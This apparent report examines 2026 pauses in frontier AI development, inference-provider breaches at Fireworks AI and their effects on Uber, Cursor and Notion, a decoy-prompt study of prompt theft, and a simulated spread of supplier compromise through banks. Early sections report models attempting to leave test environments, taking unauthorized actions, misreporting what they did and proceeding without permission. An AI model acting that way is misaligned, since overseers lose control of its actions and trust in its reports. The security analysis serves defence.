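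Outside tests needed a different condition because Anthropic doesn't control the testers' computers. It asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the same practices: no internet access by default, a check of the environment before each evaluation, explicit limits in the instructions, and real-time monitoring. Anthropic could insist on this because the testers need access to its models. The shop has no such leverage over the companies that supply its gateway library and model.

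Anthropic disclosed these pauses a month after reporting the first incidents. It had previously argued that it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety guardrails, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026).

### Tens of thousands of incidents and a cancelled release

In late September the problem turned out to be much larger than the published cases. Kanchwala (2026), relaying reporting by Axios in *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which leading models had behaved in ways that independent evaluators would consider problematic. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

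A total like this is hard to use as a trigger without knowing how many runs produced it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, which the company had designed so that the model could complete the task only by leaving. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. The rate should be lower in ordinary work, but developers run so many agents that even a low rate produces many attempts. A better trigger would be a rate for one kind of serious action, or a single case in which an agent reaches an outside system.

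OpenAI responded by pausing the training of its most capable models until it had stronger safeguards. This may have been a new pause or an extension of the hold it had announced in August on its largest run. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the review was going more slowly than he would like. Some of the incidents had occurred in real use rather than in tests, but neither of the responses Kanchwala describes, the training pause at OpenAI and an outside review at Anthropic, took a model away from customers.

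On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead without asking the user's permission.

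OpenAI found the faults before any company had built a product on GPT-6.1 Astra, so it lost only a planned release and some of the money it had spent on training. If it had found them a month after release, every application using the model would have had the same faults, and withdrawing the model would have broken those applications.

The decision also shows why "safe enough" is hard to define as a threshold. In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Kobie (2026) reports that Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its task and "avoiding laziness". An agent that asks permission for everything will never exceed its instructions, but few people would want to use it. OpenAI evidently had a threshold, since the model failed to meet it, but outsiders don't know what score would have passed.

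### Anthropic's six-week delay

In its last halt of the period, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on November 30. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as people intend. Amodei said there had been no security incident or credible concern about one, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

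The six-week halt applies to pretraining, though news reports described it in different ways. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, and Lotz lists paused launches among the voluntary steps in Amodei's essay. A model that has not begun pretraining is normally months from release, so customers would not notice the halt in December.

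The delay came with a large transfer of staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The transfer makes the pause more credible, since leaving computers idle does not by itself improve security. It also partly answers a reader who wondered, in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. An outside evaluator with access to the training schedule could settle that question.

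Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. He thinks the model behind this estimate gives a slightly low figure. The estimate does not include the benefit of starting a training run with better-protected weights, which may be considerable even if AI progress hardly slows.

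Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving future models until 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law that sets this waiting period at perhaps 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Lifland is more positive, and estimates that keeping to the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, considerably more than the pretraining delay would.

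The waiting period also gives developers time to check a new model for hidden faults. Two weeks of tests could reveal a fault before the model writes code or designs training tasks for its successor, which would limit the fault to one generation.

### Which written policies require a halt

Each of the three largest American developers has a written safety policy that could require a pause. They revise these policies often, so the table shows which version of each one it describes.

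| Policy | What it requires | Where the company keeps discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Safeguards and published safety evaluations, but no automatic pause in training | It may delay development if its leaders judge that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and that the danger is material |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | A halt to further development at the critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards; no release at the lower "high" level without sufficient safeguards | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
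| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025 versions) | An internal review of the safety case before the release of a model that reaches a critical capability level | It may put release or development on hold until protections are ready |

Anthropic's policy used to be the strictest on this point. According to PC Gamer, the original version required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this requirement with more flexible responses because, in the words of a board member quoted by Semafor, it did not want to be "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

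Six months later it paused some training anyway. It did not cite the policy as a reason in its August account, so the pauses appear to have been ordinary management decisions. They show that a company can halt without a rule that compels it, but nobody outside could have insisted on a halt if managers had decided differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei promises more broadly that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, though that promise depends entirely on what the company believes.

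Of these pauses, OpenAI's slowdown of GPT-6 Astra comes closest to a halt triggered by a written threshold. OpenAI tightened security and delayed the release because the model might have reached the critical level. By contrast, OpenAI attributed its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra to dishonesty and disregard for permission, which are behavioral faults that rules based on capability could easily miss.

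None of the three policies sets a trigger for a compromise across many deployments. They are based on what a model can do and whether its safeguards are sufficient. A backdoor in a gateway library or a theft of customers' keys changes neither, so thousands of companies could be exposed without any model crossing a threshold. The policies include measures to protect model weights, which reduce the chance of one kind of compromise but do not establish when to withdraw a product. A developer needs a separate response plan, with its own triggers, for that decision.

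### Whether a lone pause helps rivals

The main objection to pausing alone is that competitors keep going. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive gave this reason for the policy change in February, saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Channels TV, American officials and technology executives similarly argue that any slowdown could give China a decisive strategic advantage.

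Amodei says that a few months at most usually separate the top American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead available when it most needs one, and a six-week delay would then be longer than the entire lead.

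However, this arithmetic holds only if a developer loses a day of its lead for every day of the pause. If Lifland is right that the pretraining delay sets capabilities back by only a few days, rivals also gain only a few days. Critics can't consistently argue that the same delay is trivial for safety but disastrous for competition. This reasoning doesn't extend to a halt to all research, which neither company has tried.

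The 2026 pauses also count against the strongest form of the objection, that competition makes pauses impossible. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, Anthropic paused some of its own, and both continued to compete. But both had just found similar faults, so each risked less by pausing than it would have if its rival's models had been sound. The pauses lasted weeks, and both companies kept selling their products, so this is weak evidence that either would stop for a year while the other continued.

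Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day the company announced its November delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and a share price can move for many reasons in one day, but the rise suggests that investors do not always penalise caution.

A more persistent problem is that developers can end a voluntary pause when it becomes inconvenient. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the company's pause in August and argued that developers should take "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard rather than a fixed number of weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that market pressure will partly determine how long such efforts last. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry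 needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A rival is more likely to match a pause if it can check that it is real.

### The antitrust problem

If all the leading developers paused together, none would fall behind the others. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter that asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Anthropic wrote that it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing development to exist as soon as possible.

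The word "lawful" matters because American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and an agreement to hold back better products could look like one. The defence that such an agreement is meant to prevent harm has failed before. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The court held that it was for Congress to decide whether competition was too dangerous in a particular industry. A pause required by law would therefore carry much less antitrust risk for the companies than one they arranged among themselves.

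A company may pause on its own and say why, and a rival may independently decide to do the same. The legal risk comes from an agreement, or from conduct a court might interpret as evidence of one. Two developers therefore take a much greater risk by discussing how many weeks each will delay its next model than by exchanging technical details of a fault.

When many deployments share a compromise, disclosing the technical details may be enough to help other companies respond. OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic without the two needing to agree on a joint pause in July. After OpenAI described what its models had done, Anthropic searched its own records, found three incidents and halted the tests that had produced them.

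## Breaches at AI hosting firms, October and November 2026

In October 2026, intruders twice got into the systems of Fireworks AI, an inference provider that runs openly available models for more than 10,000 customers. Customers needed a warning like the one OpenAI's disclosure had given Anthropic, and some got it late. In November, the security company Dragos reported that intruders had been stealing data from three inference providers, none of which had noticed.

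### Two intrusions at Fireworks

On October 6, Fireworks discovered that an outsider was using its internal credentials. The intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. Those settings included access keys that customers had stored with Fireworks.

The second intrusion began on October 23, when criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day the intruder used that company to reach the machines and run an unauthorised program. Fireworks detected this the same day and saw no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after October 25, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026).

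Fireworks published two bulletins a month apart. The summary below draws on 杨's report, David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, and Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

| | October 9 bulletin | November 9 bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| What the intruder reached | Keys and tokens that a limited number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs | Also account and billing records and, for a limited set of customers, datasets and incomplete model weights |
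| What Fireworks believed was safe | Customers' models, datasets, training data and inference traffic (prompts and answers) | Inference traffic, and payment card numbers, which Fireworks does not store |

Fireworks links the attack to LLMjacking, in which thieves resell stolen access to AI models while the victim pays the bill. Greig cites Google's investigators, who have seen such thefts run up more than $100,000 in charges in one day. At that rate, a customer that learned three days late that its model key had been stolen could owe $300,000, even if the thief took no personal data.

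Fireworks kept its main service running while it revoked credentials, moved some training jobs to an isolated environment, and temporarily disabled customer dataset uploads and downloads for batch jobs and training. This limited pause fitted what Fireworks knew about the theft and spared thousands of customers an outage. But the company has not said how the intruder first got Fireworks' internal credentials, so customers cannot judge whether it has closed that route.

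### Uber: a theft one day after the discovery

An intruder used credentials stolen from Fireworks to enter a cloud storage area that Uber had created for Fireworks' work, and took names, home addresses, dates of birth and other details from images of driving licences. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) reports that Uber's security systems raised no alert because the credentials were valid. According to Uber, the credentials did not give access to any of its other systems.

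Fireworks noticed the misuse of its credentials on October 6. The intruder reached Uber's data on October 7, and Fireworks told Uber on October 9. Uber cut its data connections to Fireworks the same day. Uber did not determine until October 13 that the intruder had reached its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026). It was right to cut the connections without waiting for that finding.

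A warning on October 6 might have prevented the theft, if Uber had reacted as quickly as it did three days later. Fireworks may not have known by then that the stolen credentials gave access to Uber's storage, but it could have warned every customer that had given it such access that an intruder was using its credentials. The theft happened during the three days Uber waited for a warning. Cloudflare also waited three days for a warning about the Drift token thefts in 2025, but the thief had copied its records before the wait began.

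Drivers waited much longer than Uber to learn of the breach. Uber filed notices with state attorneys general on November 10, 32 days after Fireworks told it.

### Cursor: from old training data to a tampered extension

Cursor, an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of past coding sessions, mostly from 2025. The key was read-only, so it may have seemed low-risk. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, Fireworks exposed the key and an attacker used it to copy the sessions.

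The attacker's first key could only read old data, but a small number of the sessions contained passwords or access keys that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to get into some of the Cursor staff's online tools and found more credentials there. One of those credentials let the attacker change files on the server that delivers extensions (add-ons for Cursor's code editor) to users.

On October 29, the attacker replaced Anthropic's Claude Code extension with a malicious copy. Cursor's *Security notice* from that day says the copy was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific Time, just over 11 hours, and affected at most 5,000 users. If users requested it at an even rate, each hour of delay exposed up to 450 more people.

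The extension tried to give the attacker a way to log in to each user's computer. On most machines this would have failed, partly because of mistakes in the malicious code, but the extension still sent out details of the machine and installed scripts that kept trying to connect. Removing the extension did not remove the scripts, so Cursor asked the cloud company hosting the attacker's server to take it offline, which broke the connection for every affected machine at once. This halt was useful because Cursor could not clean its users' computers itself.

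Cursor also removed the malicious copy, closed the whole extension marketplace, replaced its keys, and rebuilt the marketplace before reopening it. It disabled other services "well beyond what the evidence required", which interrupted some features, and restored each one after a review. It has not published the cost of these interruptions. The interruptions were probably justified, since the attacker had already moved from one system to another and Cursor could not be sure where the attacker would go next.

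Cursor discovered the intrusion through its own monitoring and gives no date for any notice from Fireworks. Cursor then deactivated Fireworks' key and began replacing credentials. Its account lists these steps before the tampering, which suggests that the attacker still had a working credential while staff were replacing the others. Deactivating the key stopped further copying from the store, but the attacker no longer needed that key by then.

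Its first notice listed one malicious version of the extension, 2.1.313. The November update also listed 2.1.312. A company that had searched its software records only for 2.1.313 would have had to search again two weeks later.

### Notion: two warnings, four days apart

Notion, an app for workplace documents and notes, used Fireworks to run open models for its AI features. It also used Fireworks to sort chat transcripts into categories for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI.

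Fireworks first warned Notion on the evening of November 2 that intruders had accessed a small set of data. This turned out to be synthetic test data with no customer data in it. Notion still disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there the day after. On November 6, Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved after all. It confirmed the final dataset on November 8, and Notion contacted affected customers on November 9, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026).

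Notion's decision on November 3 is a good example of a halt on weak evidence. The first notice gave Notion little reason to think that customers had lost anything, but disconnecting caused little disruption because Insights was not essential and other hosts could run the open models. Disconnecting also kept Notion from sending more data to a supplier whose problems were still growing.

Deleting the data on November 4 is harder to judge. It removed material that another intruder might have taken, but Notion did not yet know that customer chats were involved. When Notion later needed to identify affected customers, it relied on a copy of the dataset from Fireworks. Without that copy, Notion might have been unable to identify them. It could have saved an encrypted copy on its own systems first.

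The intruders took chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the transcripts had no label showing their author or workspace, but chats can contain pasted passwords, so Notion advised affected customers to replace any credentials they had shared with its AI.

Fireworks had promised by contract not to keep Notion's data. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Notion's later finding that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". This is hard to reconcile with Fireworks' statement that it had no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked. One possible explanation is that Fireworks counted the transcripts as a stored dataset rather than as live traffic, though the difference hardly matters to the people who wrote them.

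### How long each customer waited

It is not clear which intrusion exposed Notion's data, so the table measures its delays from both discoveries.

| Customer | From discovery at Fireworks to notice | From notice to halt | From discovery to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 3 days | Same day | 3 days |
| Cursor | No published date | No published date | Unknown; the tampering came 23 days after the first discovery and 5 days after the second |
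| Notion | 27 days from October 6, or 9 days from October 24 | Overnight | 28 days or 10 days |

Notion disconnected within about half a day of receiving the warning. That was about 5% of the time between the second discovery and the disconnection, or about 2% if the data left in the first intrusion. Disconnecting immediately would have shortened Notion's exposure only slightly.

Fireworks notified other customers of the second intrusion on November 9, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). That was 16 days after it detected the intrusion and a week after its first message to Notion.

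Uber, Cursor and Notion each trace their incident to Fireworks, but David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. Different people may have used different keys. The attacker who tampered with Cursor's extension wanted access to programmers' computers, an odd aim for a group that resells access to AI models. But a customer's decision about whether to disconnect depended little on how many attackers had its data.

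### Two million prompts with decoys in them

Fireworks knew that someone had broken in, but HD Moore, the chief research officer at Dragos, looked for theft that nobody had reported. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how his team sent about two million prompts to AI services between July and November.

Each prompt contained a decoy, such as a password, a web address, a reference to a private code repository, or an access key to an empty Amazon cloud account. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team used each decoy in only one prompt to one provider and controlled the systems where anyone would try it. If someone logged in with one of the passwords, the team knew which prompt that person had read and which provider it had been sent to. The decoys work like the honeytokens that GitGuardian recommended after the LiteLLM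 theft, except that Moore put them in prompts instead of on a machine.

Attackers used decoys from three inference providers. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest, the thief took a couple of hundred Amazon keys from requests sent during a few short periods in late October, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The thief got every request sent in those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before they reached a model. This indicates that the thief was copying requests as they arrived.

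The thief tested some keys within hours and tried to use them to gain lasting access to the Amazon accounts. One attacker appears to have had access to two of the providers at once, since decoys from both turned up on the same rented server. A customer that used one of these providers as the fallback for the other would have sent its prompts to the same attacker whichever one it used.

Other leaks did not involve a break-in. On a marketplace where anyone can sell access to models, some sellers offered the lowest prices, switched on logging, and collected customers' prompts. One decoy reached the marketplace through a different router, a service that passes requests to other providers. That router had been forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. Its operator has since told Dragos that this has stopped. The customer's inventory would have listed the router and perhaps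 the provider it advertised, but not the person who read the prompt.

The experiment also tested zero data retention, a setting under which a provider promises not to store a prompt after answering it. An unnamed Chinese AI lab fetched the web addresses in more than half of the decoy prompts sent to its models between July and October. It did so for about two-thirds of the prompts marked as zero retention or no data collection, so the markings gave no visible protection.

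Even a provider that honours the setting cannot protect prompts from an attacker who copies them as they arrive. As Moore put it, "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". The setting is useful if the provider honours it, because it limits how much an attacker can take from storage, but a company should not treat it as a reason to skip a halt.

The experiment found three breached providers, but it can't show how common such breaches are across the industry because Dragos chose which services to test. It also misses every thief who copies prompts without trying the decoys, so the true number of breaches among those services could be higher. On the other hand, a visit to a web address is weaker evidence than the use of a stolen key. A program that scans prompts for dangerous links, or collects pages for training, might visit the address without any person reading the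 prompt.

In one case, people evidently read the stored prompt. Someone posted the decoy address from it in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the team had sent the prompt. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the address within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the address, so whoever posted it must have had the stored prompt.

Dragos says the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' requests along with the decoys, because the providers processed both together. This inference is strong for the periods when a thief took every decoy. The late October dates overlap with the intrusions at Fireworks, but that alone is not evidence of a connection.

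### OpenRouter removes hosts for all its customers

OpenRouter is a gateway that sends customers' requests to a pool of inference providers. On November 22, three days after Dragos published its findings, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers from its platform. It had also removed 125 endpoints (connections through which one provider offers one model) from its zero data retention category and notified all customers who might be affected. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

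When OpenRouter removes a provider, new requests can no longer reach it through OpenRouter. Removing an endpoint from the privacy category stops only the requests that require zero retention, which have to go elsewhere, so customers who don't need the privacy promise can keep using the endpoint. OpenRouter did this to withdraw a claim it could no longer support. The shop could do something similar by sending questions about delivery times to a host it has doubts about and disputed payments to one it trusts.

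A router can stop using a host with little disruption because several hosts often run the same open model. If another host takes over at once, the customer loses little, so c is small and even a modest probability of a breach is enough for p × h to justify the switch. This advantage shrinks when many customers have to move together. If ten hosts each handle 10 requests a second and the router drops three, the other seven have to handle about 14 each, or 43% more. A router's operator should find out beforehand how much extra traffic the remaining hosts can take.

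This halt still came late, as the earliest breach had begun more than four months before the announcement. The router depended on an outside researcher for its evidence, just as Uber and Notion depended on Fireworks.

### What each party can halt

Fireworks, its customers and a router can each stop different parts of a compromise like this.

| Who halts | What they can stop | What they cannot stop |
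|---|---|---|
| The breached host | The intruder's access to its own systems, and any feature that is leaking data, for all customers at once | Use of copied keys to other companies' systems |
| A customer | Its own traffic to the host, and every key it has issued to the host | Leaks from other customers, or use of data already copied |
| A router | New requests to the host from everyone who connects through the router | Requests from customers who connect to the host directly |

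The breached host usually has the best evidence and the strongest reason to delay warning customers. Cursor and Notion moved their inference work away from Fireworks. A host that expects to lose customers when it warns them may want to finish its investigation first, hoping to report a smaller problem. A contract can counter this by requiring a first notice within, say, 24 hours of discovery, which is shorter than many legal deadlines.

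Customers have less to lose from a halt, but they need to know about the problem and which keys it affects. Only Uber could close the storage it had opened for Fireworks, and only Cursor could deactivate the key it had issued. When Cursor found its own users' credentials in the stolen data, it emailed administrators a list of the keys to replace. It also asked the services that had issued those keys to revoke them, which protects even users who never open the email.

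A router, which sits between the host and its customers, has less reason than the host to play down a breach, and it can act for thousands of customers who would each take hours or days to decide. But one router quietly forwarded prompts to a marketplace, so customers can't assume that a router is safer than a host.

### Warnings that arrive in pieces

Fireworks said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' datasets. Three days into an investigation, a statement like this can mean that investigators checked the records and found nothing, or that they had not checked yet. Readers tend to assume the first. A customer that relied on the bulletin and stayed connected was still exposed when the second intrusion came on October 24, 15 days after Uber had disconnected.

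The notices to Notion came in stages, which created a different risk. A company with a stricter rule for disconnecting, such as "disconnect only if customer data is affected", would have stayed connected on November 2 and started its response on November 6. A better rule is for the customer to disconnect, even if it knows of no loss of its own, when an intruder has used a supplier's internal credentials and the supplier holds keys or data that matter. The customer then stays disconnected until it hears which systems the intruder could reach.

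Each company in the chain also has to decide whether to pass on an incomplete warning. Notion learned on November 6 that customer data might be involved but wrote to the affected customers on November 9, once it had the final dataset. Waiting spared the other 99% of workspaces a false alarm, but it also gave a thief three more days to use any password pasted into an affected chat. Intruders may have had the chats since October 24 or earlier, so most of the damage from those passwords could already have happened. That makes the three-day wait a minor fault compared with the delay at Fireworks.

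A short general message on November 6 might have been a reasonable compromise. Notion could have advised all its AI users to replace any passwords they had shared in chats and said it would name the affected workspaces within days. Most recipients would have had nothing to do, so a company should send such messages sparingly.

### Protection that does not wait for a notice

Some precautions would have worked without any warning from Fireworks. Uber's alarms did not respond to a valid credential, but a restriction on which internet addresses could use it, like the one that protected Okta from the Drift thefts, would have blocked a thief working from outside Fireworks' network. Cursor has since added such restrictions to its service providers where it can.

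Sending less data also helps against an intruder inside the provider's network. If Cursor had removed every credential from the coding sessions before sharing them, the attacker would have obtained old sessions but no access to Cursor's tools. Automatic scanners can find most keys, because many follow a recognisable pattern, but they can easily miss a password typed in an ordinary sentence.

A customer can also use Moore's method. The shop could occasionally send each host a test prompt containing a decoy key unique to that host. If anyone tries to use a key, the shop knows which host to disconnect, and p is close to 1 because no honest user has a reason to try it. A team can safely let such an alarm trigger an automatic halt if another host is ready to take over.

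Sending more decoys helps because thieves may copy traffic only part of the time. If a thief records one hour of traffic a day, a shop that sends one decoy a day at a random time has about a 4% chance each day of having it copied, while a shop that sends one every hour is certain to have one copied on the first day. The alarm goes off when the thief tries the key, which in Moore's experiment sometimes happened within hours.

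## A simulation of an AI supplier's compromise spreading through banks

An intruder's theft of Uber's data through Fireworks did not harm Notion. But banks lend to each other, so a bank can lose money even if it never used the compromised supplier. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates how such losses could spread. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells software for detecting financial crime.

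All the data are synthetic. Leytes chose them to resemble published statistics on AI suppliers and interbank lending but did not fit them to any country. Leytes warns against reading the results as forecasts.

### The parts of the model

| Part | What it stands for | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Firms that provide models, hosting or data services for work such as fraud screening and credit decisions | 60 |
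| Banks | 13 global, 75 regional and 132 community banks | 220 |
| Supplier links | One bank's use of one supplier | 2,476, or about 11 per bank |
| Interbank links | Money that one bank could lose if another gets into trouble | 1,400 |
| Customers | A single total for each bank | 220 totals |

Each run begins with one compromised supplier and lasts 25 to 30 simulated days. Every day, the compromise can spread to other suppliers. If a sound supplier shares at least one bank with each of m compromised suppliers, its probability of becoming compromised is

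1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

where α, the chance of catching the compromise from any one of them, is 0.10. The probability is therefore 10% with one such supplier and 41% with five. A compromised supplier has a probability γ of 0.18 of completing its repair each day, so repairs take 5.6 days on average. Once repaired, it is immune.

Compromised suppliers also harm the banks that use them. Each bank has an impairment level x, from 0 (working normally) to 1 (not working at all). On any day, a compromised supplier harms a given bank with probability

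h = β × (s / A) × (0.5 + d)

Here s is the bank's exposure to the supplier, A is its total assets, d is its dependence on AI (from 0 to 1), and β is a scaling factor of 6. (This h is a probability, unlike the hourly harm h in earlier sections.) When harm occurs, x rises by a random amount between 0.10 and 0.35, and the published algorithm has no step that lowers it.

Losses then pass between banks. Once bank i's impairment reaches 0.40, every bank with money at stake in it takes a loss. Bank j's total loss for the day is

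Lⱼ = Σ wᵢⱼ × η × xᵢ

The sum covers all the banks that have reached 0.40 or failed. The amount bank j has at stake in bank i is wᵢⱼ, and η, the share it loses if bank i stops working completely, is 0.55. A failed bank counts as x = 1. Bank j itself fails if

Lⱼ > (1 − φ) × κⱼ × Aⱼ

where κⱼ is its capital as a share of its assets, and φ, set at 0.06, allows for assets it has to sell cheaply in a crisis. In other words, a bank fails when one day's loss exceeds 94% of its capital.

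### An example with one supplier and three banks

The equation for h divides s by the bank's assets, A. Leytes defines s as a share of the bank's AI-driven operations, so the result would depend on whether assets are measured in millions or billions. In this example, s is instead the dollar value of the bank's business that passes through the supplier, so s / A is a fraction without units. The banks' figures are invented.

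Bank 1 has assets of $100 billion, sends $10 billion of business through the supplier and has a d of 0.5. Its daily probability of harm is 6 × 0.1 × 1 = 60%. Bank 2 has half the assets and sends a quarter as much business through the supplier, so its probability is 30%. Bank 3 does not use the supplier, but it has lent Bank 1 $20 billion and has only $6 billion of capital. It fails if it loses more than $5.64 billion in a day.

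Suppose that the supplier stays compromised for three days and harms Bank 1 on each of them.

| Day | Bank 1's impairment | Bank 3's loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | None, because Bank 1 is below 0.40 | All three banks survive |
| 2 | 0.45 | 20 × 0.55 × 0.45 = $4.95 billion | Bank 3 survives |
| 3 | 0.60 | 20 × 0.55 × 0.60 = $6.6 billion | Bank 3 fails |

The supplier harms Bank 2 only once, which leaves Bank 2 below 0.40. But Bank 2 has lent $5 billion to Bank 3, so it loses $2.75 billion when Bank 3 fails. It survives because it has $6 billion of capital.

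The supplier harmed Bank 1 most, but Bank 1 cannot fail in this model because banks fail only through losses on loans to other banks. The example also needed an enormous loan. International rules generally limit a large bank's exposure to any one counterparty to a quarter of its core capital. Within that limit, a lender in this model would lose at most about 14% of its capital when a borrower failed, and would fail only if seven such borrowers failed on the same day. Leytes describes the pattern of interbank links but not the size of the loans, so it is hard to tell how realistic the simulated failures are.

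### How losses grow with the supplier's connections

Leytes groups suppliers by criticality, a score that also determines how many banks tend to use them. The most critical supplier serves 194 of the 220 banks. The results below come from 20 runs of each scenario.

| Scenario | Impaired banks at the peak (mean) | Mean loss | Loss exceeded in one run in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier of low criticality | 12 | About $0 | About $0 |
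| One of medium criticality | 71 | $194 billion | $612 billion |
| One of top criticality | 128 | $1,612 billion | $3,104 billion |
| Two of top criticality at once | 187 | $3,021 billion | $5,890 billion |
| One of top criticality, with repairs taking twice as long | 152 | $2,342 billion | $4,774 billion |
| One of top criticality, with more interbank links | 141 | $2,113 billion | $4,418 billion |

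The top suppliers are about three times as critical as the middle group, but compromising one causes more than eight times the loss. Compromising ten randomly chosen minor suppliers at once impaired about 27 banks and caused almost no loss. In this model, compromising one supplier that nearly everyone uses does far more damage than compromising many small ones.

The experiments do not show how losses vary with market share. Leytes assigns market shares at random and uses them only in a separate method for ranking suppliers. The number of banks a supplier serves is the closest substitute.

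Losses were larger when banks had more links to each other. Mean losses rose by 31% in the denser network, while halving the number of links cut the 95th-percentile loss (the loss exceeded in one run in 20) by 22%. In another test, 0.5% of customers withdrew their money from impaired banks each day, which raised the 95th-percentile loss by about 18%. A public announcement that a bank had disconnected its fraud screening might set off similar withdrawals.

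### Which suppliers to watch

The ranking method, CFC-GNN, estimates which suppliers would cause a cascade among banks if compromised. It averages the predictions of two standard machine-learning models and adds a small bonus for suppliers that serve many banks. The number of banks served was the most useful input, followed by the severity of past incidents, repair time, the supplier's criticality and the time taken to detect problems.

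The usual measure of such a method is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen dangerous supplier above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 0.697 |
| Ranking by services to the largest banks | 0.744 |
| Simulating a compromise of each supplier | 0.786 |
| Random forest, a standard machine-learning model | 0.805 |
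| CFC-GNN | 0.817 |

With only 60 suppliers, the method's lead over the random forest could easily be due to chance. Leytes also acknowledges that the same simulator produced both the attacks and the correct answers, which inflates the method's score. The score fell to 0.791 on a newly generated set of banks and suppliers. Severity, criticality and repair time unsurprisingly mattered in the results, because they were part of the formula that generated the incident records.

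### A very contagious compromise

The large losses depend heavily on α. The average supplier shares a bank with about 41 others, so one compromised supplier would infect about four more on the first day. Over the course of its repair, the number is

R₀ = α × k / γ = 0.10 × 41 / 0.18 ≈ 22.8

where k is the number of suppliers that share a bank with it. An outbreak tends to die out only if R₀ is below 1. Even if every supplier repaired itself in one day, R₀ would be 4.1. With the usual repair time, α would have to be below 0.0044, less than a twentieth of the assumed value.

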